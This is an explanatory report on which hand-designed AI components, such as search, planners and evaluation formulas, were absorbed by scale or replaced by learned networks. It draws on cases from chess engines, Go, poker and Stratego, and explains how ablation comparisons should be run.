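# Which hand-engineered AI components were absorbed by scale and which persisted

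## What does it mean for a component to be absorbed by scale?

AI systems usually combine a learned model with parts that people designed, such as a procedure that looks ahead through possible moves, an index of documents, or a program that checks answers. The chess program Stockfish once scored positions with a hand-written formula based on concepts from chess experts. A neural network scored positions better, and in July 2023 the developers deleted the formula. It made up about a quarter of the code, and removing it lowered Stockfish's rating by roughly two points on the Elo scale that ranks players, according to the developers' note in NextChessMove's *Remove classical evaluation*.

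People in AI often describe such a part as "absorbed by scale", where scale means larger networks, more training data and more computation. The phrase covers several different events. Forecasting what will happen to today's hand-designed parts, including the checks that people run on AI systems from outside, requires distinguishing these events.

### Six kinds of component

An external component is a part of an AI system that people designed and that runs outside the learned model. Six kinds come up again and again:

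- Search tries out many possible continuations and compares them before choosing one. A chess program plays through millions of move sequences before it moves.
- Retrieval looks up information that the model may not hold. A legal assistant program fetches the relevant statutes and adds them to the user's question.
- Tools are programs that the model can operate. A language model sends a long multiplication to a calculator.
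- Planners divide a task into steps or spell out what it requires. In a coding system that Anthropic described in March 2026, a planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a full product specification.
- Verifiers judge whether a proposed answer is correct. A unit test runs a piece of code and compares the result with the expected one.
- Ensembles combine the outputs of several models, or of several runs of one model. Five image classifiers vote on a label.

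The kinds overlap. Anthropic's coding system also has an evaluator, a verifier that uses a tool (a browser-control program) to click through the finished application. The planner and the evaluator are language models with special instructions, so "external" means outside the model that does the main work.

### Some terms from machine learning

A neural network computes its output from its input using adjustable numbers called parameters, and training adjusts these to reduce errors. Game programs use a policy network to propose moves for a given position and a value network to estimate the outcome. Together they make search practical, because the program can consider only the moves that the policy network rates highly, and can stop after a few moves and use the value network's estimate instead of playing to the end.

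Reinforcement learning trains networks by trial and reward, without examples of the right move. Richard Sutton, a founder of the field, explained in a 2025 interview with Patel (*Richard Sutton*) how this can work when the reward is far away. When a chess program captures a piece, its estimate of winning goes up, and that rise reinforces the capture immediately, long before the game is over. With language models, the reward often comes from checking a final answer. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a trillion-parameter model on mathematics this way, without any human-written reasoning to imitate.

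Distillation means training one model to reproduce the outputs of another model or of a whole system. It can take the place of learning by trial and error (reinforcement learning) and use less compute. When Tang and colleagues trained a smaller model, with 104 billion parameters, on an expert model's written reasoning, it did at least as well as the same model did after a long run of reinforcement learning.

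Inference-time compute is the computation spent using a model rather than training it. The trillion-parameter model has settings for how long it reasons. On the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics contest, it scored 64.0% at the low setting, using about 2,400 tokens (word fragments) per answer, and 91.0% at the high setting, using about 20,800. A difference this large matters when comparing systems, because many external components also increase the computation spent on each answer.

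### Sutton's essay and two replies

The best-known argument about the fate of hand-designed parts is Sutton's (2019) short essay *The Bitter Lesson*. Looking back over 70 years of AI research, Sutton concluded that general methods that exploit computation beat methods that build in human knowledge "by a large margin". He attributes this mostly to the falling cost of computation. Researchers plan a project as if the available computation were fixed, which leaves adding knowledge as nearly the only way to improve a program. The added knowledge helps for a while, but progress then levels off, and an approach with less knowledge and more computation overtakes the original one.

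Sutton drew his cases from several fields. The chess machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. In a 1970s speech recognition competition sponsored by DARPA, the US military's research agency, statistical models beat systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Vision researchers dropped hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes once neural networks did better.

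Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" names two methods that "seem to scale arbitrarily", search and learning. Search is a component outside the network, and in Sutton's account of computer Go, researchers went wrong by spending years on ways to avoid it. The essay therefore doesn't support the belief that the network will eventually absorb everything around it. As Patel remarked to Sutton, people have used the essay to justify scaling up language models, and it is easy to go from there to that belief.

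The essay does not establish what will happen to the other kinds of component either. A planner that follows hand-written steps looks like the built-in knowledge that Sutton expects to lose out. A proof checker is harder to classify. People designed it, but it holds almost no knowledge of how to find a proof, and it lets a system use more computation, since a program can generate thousands of attempts and keep one that passes. Sutton is unsure how to classify even language models. He told Patel that they exploit massive computation but are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge", and that systems which learn from experience may overtake them. He also called the bitter lesson an observation about one period of history, which need not hold for the next 70 years.

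The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within a week with *A Better Lesson* (2019), arguing that human design had moved to other parts of the system. His main example was the convolutional network, then the standard design for labelling images. Its designers built in the fact that an object can appear anywhere in the frame, because making the network learn this from data would raise the cost of training by orders of magnitude. People also choose the rest of the architecture and the training procedure, and they collect and label the data. Brooks argued that assembling a training set large enough to teach a network that stop signs stay red in any light would be "just as much building knowledge in" as writing a colour-processing stage by hand. He wanted researchers to count everything a solution requires, including human ingenuity and electricity.

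Sutton and Brooks agree on the facts more than their titles suggest. Sutton acknowledges in his essay that modern vision networks still build in convolution and certain invariances. They disagree about whether such choices are a small remainder or the same human work in a new place. Later evidence gives Brooks some support. Rezaee (2026), in *The Illusion of Replacement*, reviewed 186 papers on whether language models can replace architectures specialised for tables, graphs, proteins and other structured data. In several of these fields, researchers first tried a general model that read everything as text, found it inadequate, and then put the structure back in another form. For instance, researchers added symbols for three-dimensional shape to one protein model's vocabulary. Rezaee concludes that specialisation is "relocated rather than eliminated". One person screened the papers, so how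 widely the pattern holds is less certain than the individual cases.

Sutton's first example is Deep Blue, the machine that beat Kasparov at chess. Michael Nielsen, a writer on science and computing, reads it as a hybrid of search and knowledge. At its peak it searched roughly 200 million positions a second, but it also scored positions with about 8,000 features, many of which encoded expert knowledge. One feature concerned rooks placed behind a pawn that can capture an enemy pawn, and Deep Blue's builders considered it critical in the second game of the 1997 match. Nielsen accepts that AlphaZero, a later program that learned chess from the rules alone by playing against itself, supports Sutton. But he guesses that the same approach would have lost badly to Deep Blue in 1997, though he admits he has no evidence. Sutton says that general methods are "ultimately" the most effective, and Nielsen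 complains that the word could mean five years or a hundred. The claim therefore doesn't help an engineer decide whether to keep a component this year.

### Four outcomes

Since "absorbed" has to be a claim about a particular component at a particular time, it needs a definition that someone could check. Four outcomes cover most of the history:

- A component is absorbed when a model without it does as well as or better than a model with it, at comparable cost.
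- It is kept for training only when it produces data or rewards during training and engineers switch it off in use.
- It is replaced by a learned module when its job remains separate, but a trained network now does that job instead of hand-written rules.
- It has persisted when it still improves the strongest systems while they are in use.

By these definitions, Stockfish's formula was replaced by a learned module. The program still scores positions in a separate step, but a network now does the scoring, inside a search that people wrote. For the 2026 release, Stockfish's developers also used a network from a different program, Leela, to rescore hundreds of billions of training positions. Leela's network belongs under training only, because it shapes what Stockfish's network learns but takes no part in the games. The release also fits Brooks's argument, because the developers redesigned the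 network's inputs by hand and added features for pairs of pawns.

The words "at comparable cost" exclude many cases. Rezaee distinguishes eight senses in which one system can replace another, including equal accuracy, equal computation and equal robustness. In his clearest case, Tan and colleagues removed the language model from each of three forecasting systems built around one. Across thirteen datasets, the versions without language models did better in most comparisons and took up to a thousand times less time to train and use. Someone who had looked only at the accuracy of the original systems could have concluded that language models had absorbed specialised forecasting methods, even though the systems didn't need their language models.

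### The removal test

Tan and colleagues' procedure is the right one in general. The way to measure what a component contributes today is to remove it and keep everything else the same, including the model and the total compute budget. Repeating the test with a stronger model shows whether that contribution shrinks as models improve.

Instead, people usually compare an old system with a new one. Suppose a company's old model completes 60% of its tasks with a planner, and its new model completes 75% without one. This doesn't establish that the new model made the planner unnecessary, because the company never tested the old model without the planner or the new model with it. The table adds those two missing results for two imaginary cases.

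| Invented scores | Without planner | With planner |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 50% | 60% |
| New model, case A | 75% | 75% |
| New model, case B | 75% | 85% |

In case A, the new model has absorbed the planner. In case B, the planner would still add ten points, which the company loses by leaving it out. The company's two measurements, 60% and 75%, are the same in both cases.

A little algebra shows why. Write S for a system's score and g for the gain from the component, so that g(old) = S(old model with planner) − S(old model without), and likewise for g(new). The company's comparison then comes apart as follows:

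S(new without) − S(old with) = [S(new without) − S(old without)] − g(old)

With the invented numbers, 15 = 25 − 10, where 25 is the improvement in the model and 10 is the planner's value to the old model. The company needs to know g(new), the planner's value to the new model. The equation doesn't include g(new), so no result of this comparison could settle whether the planner still helps.

The budget matters for a similar reason. Suppose that in case B the planner doubles the computation per task, and that the new model without a planner reaches 84% when it uses the same amount of computation for longer reasoning. The planner itself then accounts for one of the ten points, and extra inference-time compute accounts for the rest. Real cost differences can be far larger than double. In one of Anthropic's comparisons, the full harness (the program around a language model that calls it repeatedly,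 keeps state, and gives it tools and instructions) cost over 20 times as much as a single agent working alone. The harness produced a playable game and the single agent did not, but we can't tell from that pair of runs how much of the difference came from the design and how much from the extra spending. The engineer who built the harness later tried to strip it down all at once, could not tell which components mattered, and switched to removing them one at a time.

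Published studies often carry out only part of the test. *Battery-Sim-Agent* (2026) describes a language-model agent that estimates a battery's hidden parameters by running simulations. On eight test cases with the complete harness, the average error was 30.08% for a model with 7 billion parameters, 4.02% for one with 14 billion and 3.33% for one with 32 billion. The researchers then removed parts of the harness from the largest model. Without its memory of earlier rounds, the error rose to 32.94%, about as bad as the smallest model with the complete harness. Both the model and the memory mattered a great deal in these cases, but the study removed parts at only one model size, so it doesn't show whether a still larger model would need the memory less.

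*VeriTrace* (2026), on agents that carry out long research tasks, includes the second step. Removing the part that revises the agent's schema, its working picture of the topic, cut the score by 4.61 points with a 27-billion-parameter model and by 1.43 points with a stronger one. The component still helped the stronger model, but by less, as one would expect if scale were absorbing it. The evidence is thin, though. The experiment used 26 queries, which the researchers picked because the agent with the smaller model restructured its work on them, and this probably exaggerates the effect for that model.

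Tang and colleagues report a similar change in training. Their 104-billion-parameter model needed a hand-designed reward to structure its reasoning and check its own work, while their trillion-parameter model did both without one. They call such hand-crafted aids "completely redundant" at the larger size. That claim is too broad for their own system, because every stage of training kept another hand-written rule, which gave an answer credit only if it used the prescribed tags and then stopped. In tests, a looser rule had led the smaller model to append endless garbled text.

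*Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026), a study of parts inside small language models, cautions that removing a part after training is not equivalent to training without it. The same caution applies to external components. A model that always had a search engine during training may never have learned to work without one, in which case switching the engine off will make it look more necessary than it is. A fairer test would train a second model without the engine from the start, but this is expensive for the largest models.

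## What happened to expert knowledge and search in chess and Go?

A chess program has two main parts, the search and the evaluation function that scores the positions it reaches. IBM's engineers designed both parts of Deep Blue by hand. Today's strongest programs still have a hand-written search but learn the evaluation.

### From chess books to a small network

Deep Blue's designers wanted its chess chip to contain every evaluation term from chess books and further terms for every known weakness of computer players, with room for more if new weaknesses appeared. They listed these aims in their slides for Hot Chips, a conference on processor design. The machine used 480 of these chips. In *Deep Blue*, Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) include the complex evaluation function among the reasons for the victory over Kasparov, along with the chips themselves, parallel search at several levels, and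 an emphasis on extending the search along selected lines.

Stockfish followed a similar plan until August 2020, and its developers tuned the hand-written formula by playing huge numbers of test games. They then added a small neural network of a type called NNUE, which shogi (Japanese chess) programmers had used first. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation* explains that a typical move changes only a few of the network's inputs, so the program recalculates only part of the network each time and can run it on an ordinary processor. The developers trained the network on millions of positions scored by searches of moderate depth.

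The neural network roughly halved the number of positions Stockfish could search per second, but the program still became stronger, according to *Stockfish NNUE*, a chess wiki article. In the developers' first test, over 60,000 games, it gained about 93 Elo.

Elo ratings summarise game results in one number per player, and only the differences between the numbers carry meaning. If one player's rating is d points above another's, the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a win, is

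expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 93 points gives an expected score of 63%, and a lead of 400 points gives 91%.

For three more years the developers kept the old formula in the program without improving it. They thought its code might supply extra inputs to the network or help the search, but this "did not materialize", as they wrote in the 2023 note on NextChessMove. By then the program used the formula only to score positions that a large material advantage had nearly decided, where its speed made up for its inaccuracy. Stockfish's documentation, as quoted in a Lichess post called *SF wiki exploration*, rates the formula about 250 Elo below the network.

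Stockfish 16.1, released in 2024, was the first version without the formula. It replaced the formula's last use, evaluating easily decided positions, with a second, smaller network. In 2026, Stockfish 19 dropped the smaller network and used the main one for these positions too, which improved play where the smaller network had done badly.

Around the same time, hand-designed chess knowledge returned elsewhere. Stockfish 18, also from 2026, added "threat inputs" to its network. The existing inputs recorded where the pieces stand, and the new ones mark pairs of pieces in which the first attacks the square of the second. A large network could work this out from the piece positions, but Stockfish's has to be small and fast because the program can search more than 500 million positions a second on the best hardware. Presumably it helps to do this step in advance.

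Stockfish 18 gained up to 46 Elo over its predecessor, but that figure also includes changes to the search. The developers' note in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20251112-0949* (2025) estimates that the threat inputs alone added 13.9 Elo, plus or minus 1.9, based on one test on ARM processors. The work on these inputs had taken over half a year. Less than three months later, according to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260204-1726* (2026), the developers deleted the inputs that mark attacks on kings, saving 13 megabytes, and found no meaningful loss of strength in two tests.

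A Deep Blue feature included a judgement about how good or bad something was, whereas a threat input only identifies a relation between two pieces, and training determines its value. Threat inputs are also much easier to test and discard.

Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program with a much larger network, has benefited from human design in a similar way. Its recent networks are transformers, the type of network behind language models. A transformer has no built-in information about the relative positions of its inputs, so designers have to supply it. The usual methods for text treat nearby items as more closely related, which suits chess poorly because a bishop in one corner can attack the opposite corner. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) added a component that uses the whole board position to calculate how strongly each square should influence every other. In a test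 with small networks, it added 83 Elo compared with the simplest encoding. Replacing Leela's earlier full-size network with a Chessformer of about the same size made the complete program, including its search, over 100 Elo stronger. Leela then won a knockout cup of 32 programs, beating Stockfish in the final.

*Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024), an earlier paper in the same line of work, reported matching another group's chess transformer with 30 times less computation. It concluded that design for a particular domain can "in large part replace the need for model scale". This is close to Brooks's view that human design moves elsewhere in the system when learning takes over. Still, people only gave Chessformer's network a place to represent geometric patterns, and it learns the patterns themselves from data.

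The essay *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* treats Stockfish as a counterexample to Sutton. Stockfish's developers borrowed deep learning from Leela, used a network hundreds of times smaller than Leela's, and won because their search was more efficient. This is a good objection to the view that the biggest network will win. It is a weaker objection to Sutton's own essay, because Sutton recommends search as well as learning, and because Stockfish's large gain in 2020 came from replacing an expert formula with a learned one.

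### How AlphaZero's search teaches its network

In Go, programmers never had an evaluation formula as good as the ones for chess, and learning mattered earlier. The first versions of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, trained on thousands of games by human amateurs and professionals. Google DeepMind (2017) then announced AlphaGo Zero, which skipped the human games and started from random play against itself. It won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated a human champion. AlphaGo Zero evaluated positions using only its value estimate, without playing them out to the end. It still had the rules of Go and tree search built in. AlphaZero applied the same method to chess and shogi.

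The search works by building a tree of positions, one new position at a time. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, gives a full account of it for a small chess program of the same type:

1. Starting from the current position, the program moves down the tree. At each position s it follows the move a with the highest total Q(s,a) + U(s,a).
2. When it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, it runs the network once to get a policy output (a probability for every legal move) and a value output.
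3. It carries the value back up the path, reversing it at every step because the players alternate, and updates the averages and visit counts.
4. After hundreds of such passes, it chooses a move according to the visit counts at the top of the tree.

Q is the average value that the search has found so far for a move. U is a bonus for moves that deserve more attention:

U(s,a) = c × P(s,a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

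P(s,a) is the probability the policy assigns to the move, N(s) is the number of visits to the position, N(s,a) is the number of times the search has tried the move, and c is a constant, set to 1.5 in Braun's program.

Some invented numbers show how the two terms interact. Suppose the search has visited a position 100 times. The policy gives move A a probability of 0.6, and the search has tried it 80 times with an average value of 0.10. Move B has a probability of 0.2, 9 tries and an average value of 0.12. The bonus for A is 1.5 × 0.6 × 10 / 81, or about 0.11, and the bonus for B is 1.5 × 0.2 × 10 / 10, or 0.30. Adding the average values gives totals of 0.21 for A and 0.42 for B, so the search tries B next. If B turns out badly, its average falls and the search returns to A.

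The visit counts therefore contain more information than the policy's first guess. Braun gives the example of a move that wins a pawn. The policy may favour it until the search finds a dangerous reply, after which most visits go to a safer move. Training uses this difference. If the search spent 500 of its 800 visits on one move, 240 on a second and 60 on a third, the training target for the policy is 62.5%, 30% and 7.5%. The target for the value output is mainly the result of the game. In symbols, training reduces

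L = −Σ π(a) log p(a) − Σ z(k) log v(k)

where π(a) is the share of visits that went to move a, p(a) is the policy's probability for it, z(k) is the target for each of the three possible results (win, draw or loss), and v(k) is the network's prediction. Braun adds two small terms for other predictions.

After training, the network's first guess is closer to what the search previously needed hundreds of network evaluations to find. The next search starts from this better guess and produces better training targets. This is repeated distillation, with the network plus search as the teacher and the network alone as the student.

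AlphaZero's search still needs the rules of the game to work out which position follows from each move. MuZero, which Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind described in 2020, replaced this hand-written simulator with a learned one. Its network turns the current position into an internal summary and predicts how each move would change that summary. The search then runs on these predictions. DeepMind kept AlphaZero's tree search, its policy and value outputs, and its training on visit counts. The program also still got the legal moves in the current position and the result from the game itself.

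Both players see the whole board in chess and Go. In poker and other games with hidden information, a search cannot simply start from the true position.

### How strong is a network without search?

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested whether a network trained on the results of search could play chess without searching. They had Stockfish 16 score every legal move in every position from 10 million human games on Lichess, spending 50 milliseconds on each move. This produced 15.3 billion scores and would have taken one computer about 8,864 days. They then trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict the scores. To play, their program runs the network once for each legal move and picks the move with the highest predicted score.

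The network reached a rating of 2895 against humans in fast games on Lichess, which is grandmaster level on that site. In a tournament against other programs, it reached 2299, while Stockfish with 50 milliseconds per move, which had produced the network's training data, reached 2711.

The network's ratings of 2895 against humans and 2299 in the tournament differ partly because of how the scales are defined. Elo depends on the pool of opponents, and adding 500 points to everyone in a pool would leave every prediction unchanged. Ruoss and colleagues anchored their tournament scale to the network's rating against bots on Lichess, which was 2299. They suggest three reasons why its rating against humans was higher. People on Lichess rarely play bots, so the two groups' ratings may have drifted apart. Humans often resign lost positions, while bots play on and give the network a chance to spoil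 the win. Bots may also punish its occasional tactical mistakes more severely.

The ratings differ in other pools of opponents. *CHSM8* (2026) rates the same network at 2505 and a version half its size at 2584, although the larger one had been stronger in the original tournament. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) avoids the word "grandmaster" for such networks because the evidence comes from fast online games and computer tournaments, and nobody has tested them at classical time controls.

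The network gave the same top score to many moves in a winning position, so it could keep playing without ever delivering checkmate. Ruoss and colleagues therefore let Stockfish choose the move when the five best moves all had a predicted chance of winning above 99% and Stockfish also evaluated the game as won. They also wrote a rule to reduce accidental draws by repetition. Otherwise, their system used search only in training, and it was rated about 410 Elo below the teacher.

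Monroe and colleagues trained Chessformer, one of Leela's newer networks, on games in which an earlier network had searched 600 positions per move. Its rating was 2374 when it played its policy's first choice, and 2466 when it evaluated the position after each legal move and chose the best. They anchored the ratings to the same network, rated 2299, that Ruoss and colleagues had used. In Ruoss and colleagues' tournament, AlphaZero had a rating of 2470 with a search of 400 simulations (passes down the tree). The opponents differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a recent network looking one move ahead plays about as well as AlphaZero did with a modest search.

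Miłosz and colleagues then asked whether training could improve the policy beyond imitating search. They saw two problems with imitation. Visit counts record how much the search explored each move, which isn't quite the same as which move a player without search should choose. A player without search also reaches different positions from those in the training games. So they had Leela's network play against itself without search, rewarding it for game results and penalising it for abandoning moves that the original network rated as promising.

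After 2,000 training steps, the best version was 16.6 Elo stronger than the original, plus or minus 8.3. It won 361 of their 1,000 games, drew 318 and lost 321. Even this small gain is probably an overestimate, since it is the best result from many settings. A second experiment showed that a narrow test can be misleading. Training the network only on chess puzzles raised its puzzle accuracy from 93.9% to 96.8%, but made it 258 Elo weaker at whole games.

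### What search adds to the same network

The removal test for search compares how the same network plays with and without search. The table lists four such comparisons, two from Ruoss and colleagues, one from Braun and one from *CHSM8*. "Without search" here means a single run of the network.

| Network | Without search | With search | Search per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 2470 | 400 simulations |
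| Leela (2024) | 2292 | 2858 | 400 simulations |
| Small self-play network | 1658 | 3251 | 100,000 simulations |
| ChessLFM | 1687 | 2001 | about 30 times the time |

Only the first two rows share a rating scale. They also share a search budget, so we can compare how much each network gains from search. The stronger network, Leela, gains slightly less, at 566 points compared with 693 for AlphaZero. The gains fall to 440 and 478 points if, without search, the networks instead choose by evaluating the position after each legal move. Two networks with different designs and training are not enough to establish a trend. Even if scale is absorbing search, search still adds a lot, since a lead of 566 points corresponds to an expected score of about 96%.

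The gap was even larger in DeepMind's ratings for Go, where AlphaGo Zero's network was rated 3,055 on its own and 5,185 with search.

Braun's program kept improving as its search grew, but by smaller amounts. He trained a network with 6.3 million parameters for two and a half days on one machine with eight graphics processors. Against an older Stockfish with a fixed limit on its search, the network's rating was 1,658 without search, 2,456 with 100 simulations per move, 2,925 with 1,000, 3,114 with 10,000 and 3,251 with 100,000. Running 100,000 simulations takes an estimated five seconds or less. The first 100 simulations added almost 800 points, while going from 10,000 to 100,000 added 137. Each match had only 100 games, so the individual ratings could be off by 50 points or so. A network this small also leaves a lot for search to correct.

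*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how much search could be replaced by more training in Hex, a game in which players take turns placing pieces and try to connect their two sides of the board. Jones trained about 200 networks by AlphaZero's method on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. He tested them on the 9×9 board with searches of between 1 and 512 positions. For the same playing strength, ten times as much computation in training replaced about 15 times as much computation in search, down to a search of a single position.

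Written as a formula, this means that the search computation needed for a given strength is proportional to

(training computation)^(−1.18)

At this rate, replacing a search of 512 positions with a single evaluation by a network of the same size takes about 200 times as much training. That may be worthwhile, since training is done once and search is repeated at every move. Jones had expected training to be a much worse substitute for search, because a search only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve play in all of them.

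Applying Jones's rate to chess would be risky. Hex on a 9×9 board is small enough that his best programs matched perfect play, so search eventually had nothing left to add. Chess programs show no sign of reaching that point. If the rate did hold for chess, replacing Braun's 100,000 simulations would take roughly 18,000 times Braun's training computation.

With a fixed thinking time, a developer has to choose between a large network and a large search. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) tested this in Connect Four by giving every program the same computation per move, so that larger networks got fewer search steps. Larger networks did better up to a certain size, then fell below the trend, and that size depended on the computation allowed per move. A better network can be worth more than a search. In *CHSM8*, ChessLFM took 759 milliseconds per move with search,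 and two other networks that each ran only once per move were still 50 to 70 Elo ahead of it.

Search has persisted in Stockfish and Leela, two of the top chess engines, which both combine it with a neural network. Stockfish uses a small network and an enormous search, while Leela uses a large network and a smaller search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu, 2026) cites a computer rating list from April 2026 in which Stockfish was rated 3652 and Leela 3444.

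### Look-ahead inside the network

A network may still compute something about future moves without a search program around it. In 2024, Jenner and colleagues found evidence of this in one of Leela's networks, using puzzles that are hard to solve without thinking ahead. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek describe and repeat the three experiments from that study in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025).

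In the first experiment, the researchers changed a position slightly and copied the network's internal values for one square from the changed position into the original. Copying the values had an unusually large effect on the network's choice of first move when a later move of the solution would land on that square. In the second, they cut a single internal connection that carries information from the third move's destination back to the first move's, and the probability of the correct first move fell sharply. In the third, they trained a simple classifier to predict the third move from the network's internal values.

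Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the work and found that the network contained information about positions up to seven moves ahead and about several alternative lines of play. How far the network looked ahead varied widely with the position. Training has therefore moved some of the work of search into the network, at least for tactical puzzles.

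The network can represent the right line and still play a different move. Sandmann and colleagues read out the move the network would choose after each of its 15 layers. In many puzzles, a middle layer ranked the winning move first, but the final output ranked another move first. Using the same selection criteria as Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved. The look-ahead experiments gave similar results on both groups, so the failure seems to come later, when the network chooses its move.

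In 87% of the forgotten puzzles the solution involves a sacrifice, and in 68% the network chose a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers favour safe play, which is usually sensible. When they adjusted the internal values to weaken this preference, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, examined one such case in detail in a larger Leela network. White could give checkmate in one move, but the policy gave that move a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. They traced this to the network giving too much weight to defence around one of White's own pawns. Such errors are rare, as Miłosz and colleagues found that the same kind of network solved 99.9% of checkmates in one move. It solved only 77% of those in four moves and 58% of those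 in five. A network does a fixed amount of computation for each position, which may be one reason its accuracy drops on longer lines.

Another result from Sandmann and colleagues helps explain why even a short search is useful. The network's policy output chose the wrong move in the forgotten puzzles, but in 97% of them its value output gave a better score to the position after the winning move than to the position after the chosen one. A search that tries both moves compares those scores.

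## Do games with hidden information still need search?

In poker, the opponent's cards are hidden, so a program has no single position to search from. Searching from every position that fits the evidence would not be enough, because the value of a move also depends on what the opponent believes.

### Why ordinary search fails

In *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, Brown and Sandholm demonstrate the problem with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the first player chooses secretly and the second then replies. In a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing strategy alone, both choose each option a third of the time. Suppose the first player runs a chess-style search, looking one move ahead and assuming the equilibrium reply. The search values rock, paper and scissors equally at 0, so it has no reason not to choose rock every time. But those values are correct only while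 the first player keeps choosing at random. An opponent who notices the 
repeated rock can switch to paper, which makes rock worth −1.

In poker, a bluff earns less the more often a player tries it. A program also can't analyse one part of a poker game in isolation, because the best play there may depend on what the program would have done in situations that never arose (Brown and Sandholm, 2017).

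The amount of hidden information also varies enormously between games. A player in Texas hold'em has one of 1,326 possible hands. In Fog of War chess, also called Dark Chess, players see only their own pieces and the squares those pieces can move to. Zhang and Sandholm (2025), in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*, calculate that a player often has to consider a million possible positions, and sometimes a billion. Accounting for what each player thinks the other is thinking can expand the set to 10^18. Stratego, a board game in which each player hides the types of 40 pieces, has over 10^33 possible arrangements.

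### How poker programs searched during play

In 2017, Libratus beat four top professionals over 120,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. The game has about 10^161 decision points, so Brown and Sandholm had the program first simplify it by grouping similar bets and similar hands. Libratus then computed a "blueprint" strategy for the simplified game by playing against itself.

Libratus followed the blueprint only early in a hand. No later than the third of the four betting rounds, it built a more detailed version of the rest of the hand, called a subgame, and solved it during play. If the opponent made a bet that the simplified game left out, Libratus solved a new subgame that included it.

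The new strategy also had to fit the rest of the blueprint. Libratus used the blueprint to estimate the value of each hand the opponent might hold. It then solved a modified subgame in which the opponent could either play on or take that value and stop. This pushed Libratus towards a strategy that gave the opponent no reason to play on with any hand.

According to Brown and Sandholm, programs that relied on simplification alone had never reached superhuman strength in this game. That supports the value of search, although Libratus also had a better method for computing its blueprint than earlier programs. A companion paper, *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017), reports that solving subgames repeatedly as a hand progresses leads to "far lower exploitability", meaning that the strategy loses far less against the opponent best suited to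 beat it.

*Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018) explains that Libratus always solved a subgame to the end of the hand, which took too much computation in the early rounds. Its successor Pluribus, which played against five opponents at once, could stop its search before the end of the hand. It used its blueprint for most of the first betting round and searched in every later one. The blueprint was necessarily coarse and took eight days to compute on one 64-core server, at a cost of about $144. Carnegie Mellon University reported that Pluribus beat a group of 13 professionals over 10,000 hands. Facebook put its winnings at about $5 per hand if each chip were worth a dollar.

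A newer poker network plays without search. Fan and Farina (2026), in *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained it for 63 hours on four graphics processors. Across a million hands, it beat Slumbot, a strong poker program, by 33 thousandths of a big blind (a forced bet) per hand, plus or minus 19. They don't consider this a decisive win, and it doesn't show how the network would do against the professionals who lost to Libratus.

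### Learning without search

Three well-known systems played games with even more hidden information using learning alone. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached grandmaster level in the strategy game StarCraft II, OpenAI Five beat the world champions at the team game Dota 2, and DeepMind's DeepNash played Stratego. Zhang and Sandholm say these systems lacked search largely because the search methods of the time did not scale to games larger than poker. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the same reason for DeepNash. These systems therefore don't show that search had become unnecessary.

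DeepNash was also weaker than its early results suggested. It won 42 of 50 games on an online platform, but *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) reports that most strong players had already left that site. At a demonstration during the 2023 world championship, it won 19 games and lost 9, and it lost most of its games against the highest-ranked players. Sokota and colleagues estimate that training it would cost $3 million to $4.5 million at 2025 prices.

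### Ataraxos and Obscuro

Sokota and colleagues then built Ataraxos, which does search in Stratego. They trained one network to choose moves and estimate outcomes, and a second "belief" network to predict the opponent's hidden pieces. To choose a move, the program:

1. samples possible arrangements of the hidden pieces from the belief network;
2. plays out each candidate move from these arrangements for up to 40 moves, with the move network playing both sides;
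3. averages the estimated outcomes to get a value for each candidate;
4. shifts the move network's probabilities towards the better candidates and draws a move from the result.

The last step keeps the program from always playing rock, so to speak. It chooses the probabilities π that maximise

Σ π(a) Q(a) − 0.02 × KL(π, network) − 0.002 × KL(π, reference)

where Q(a) is the estimated value of move a, and KL measures how far π departs from another set of probabilities. The reference is a nearly random way of playing. Suppose the network and the reference each rate two moves as equally likely, and the search values one of them 0.05 higher. The program then plays the better move about 91% of the time, and still plays the other one occasionally.

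This search raised the rating of Ataraxos from 2095 to 2218, an expected score of 67% against the network alone. Search added far more to Leela in chess, but the gains aren't directly comparable because Stratego players have to randomise, which narrows the margins. When Sokota and colleagues removed the term that ties the search to the network, the rating fell to 1733, well below that of the network alone, because the search had exploited quirks of its own network that other opponents didn't share. When the search used random guesses instead of the learned beliefs, the rating was 2148.

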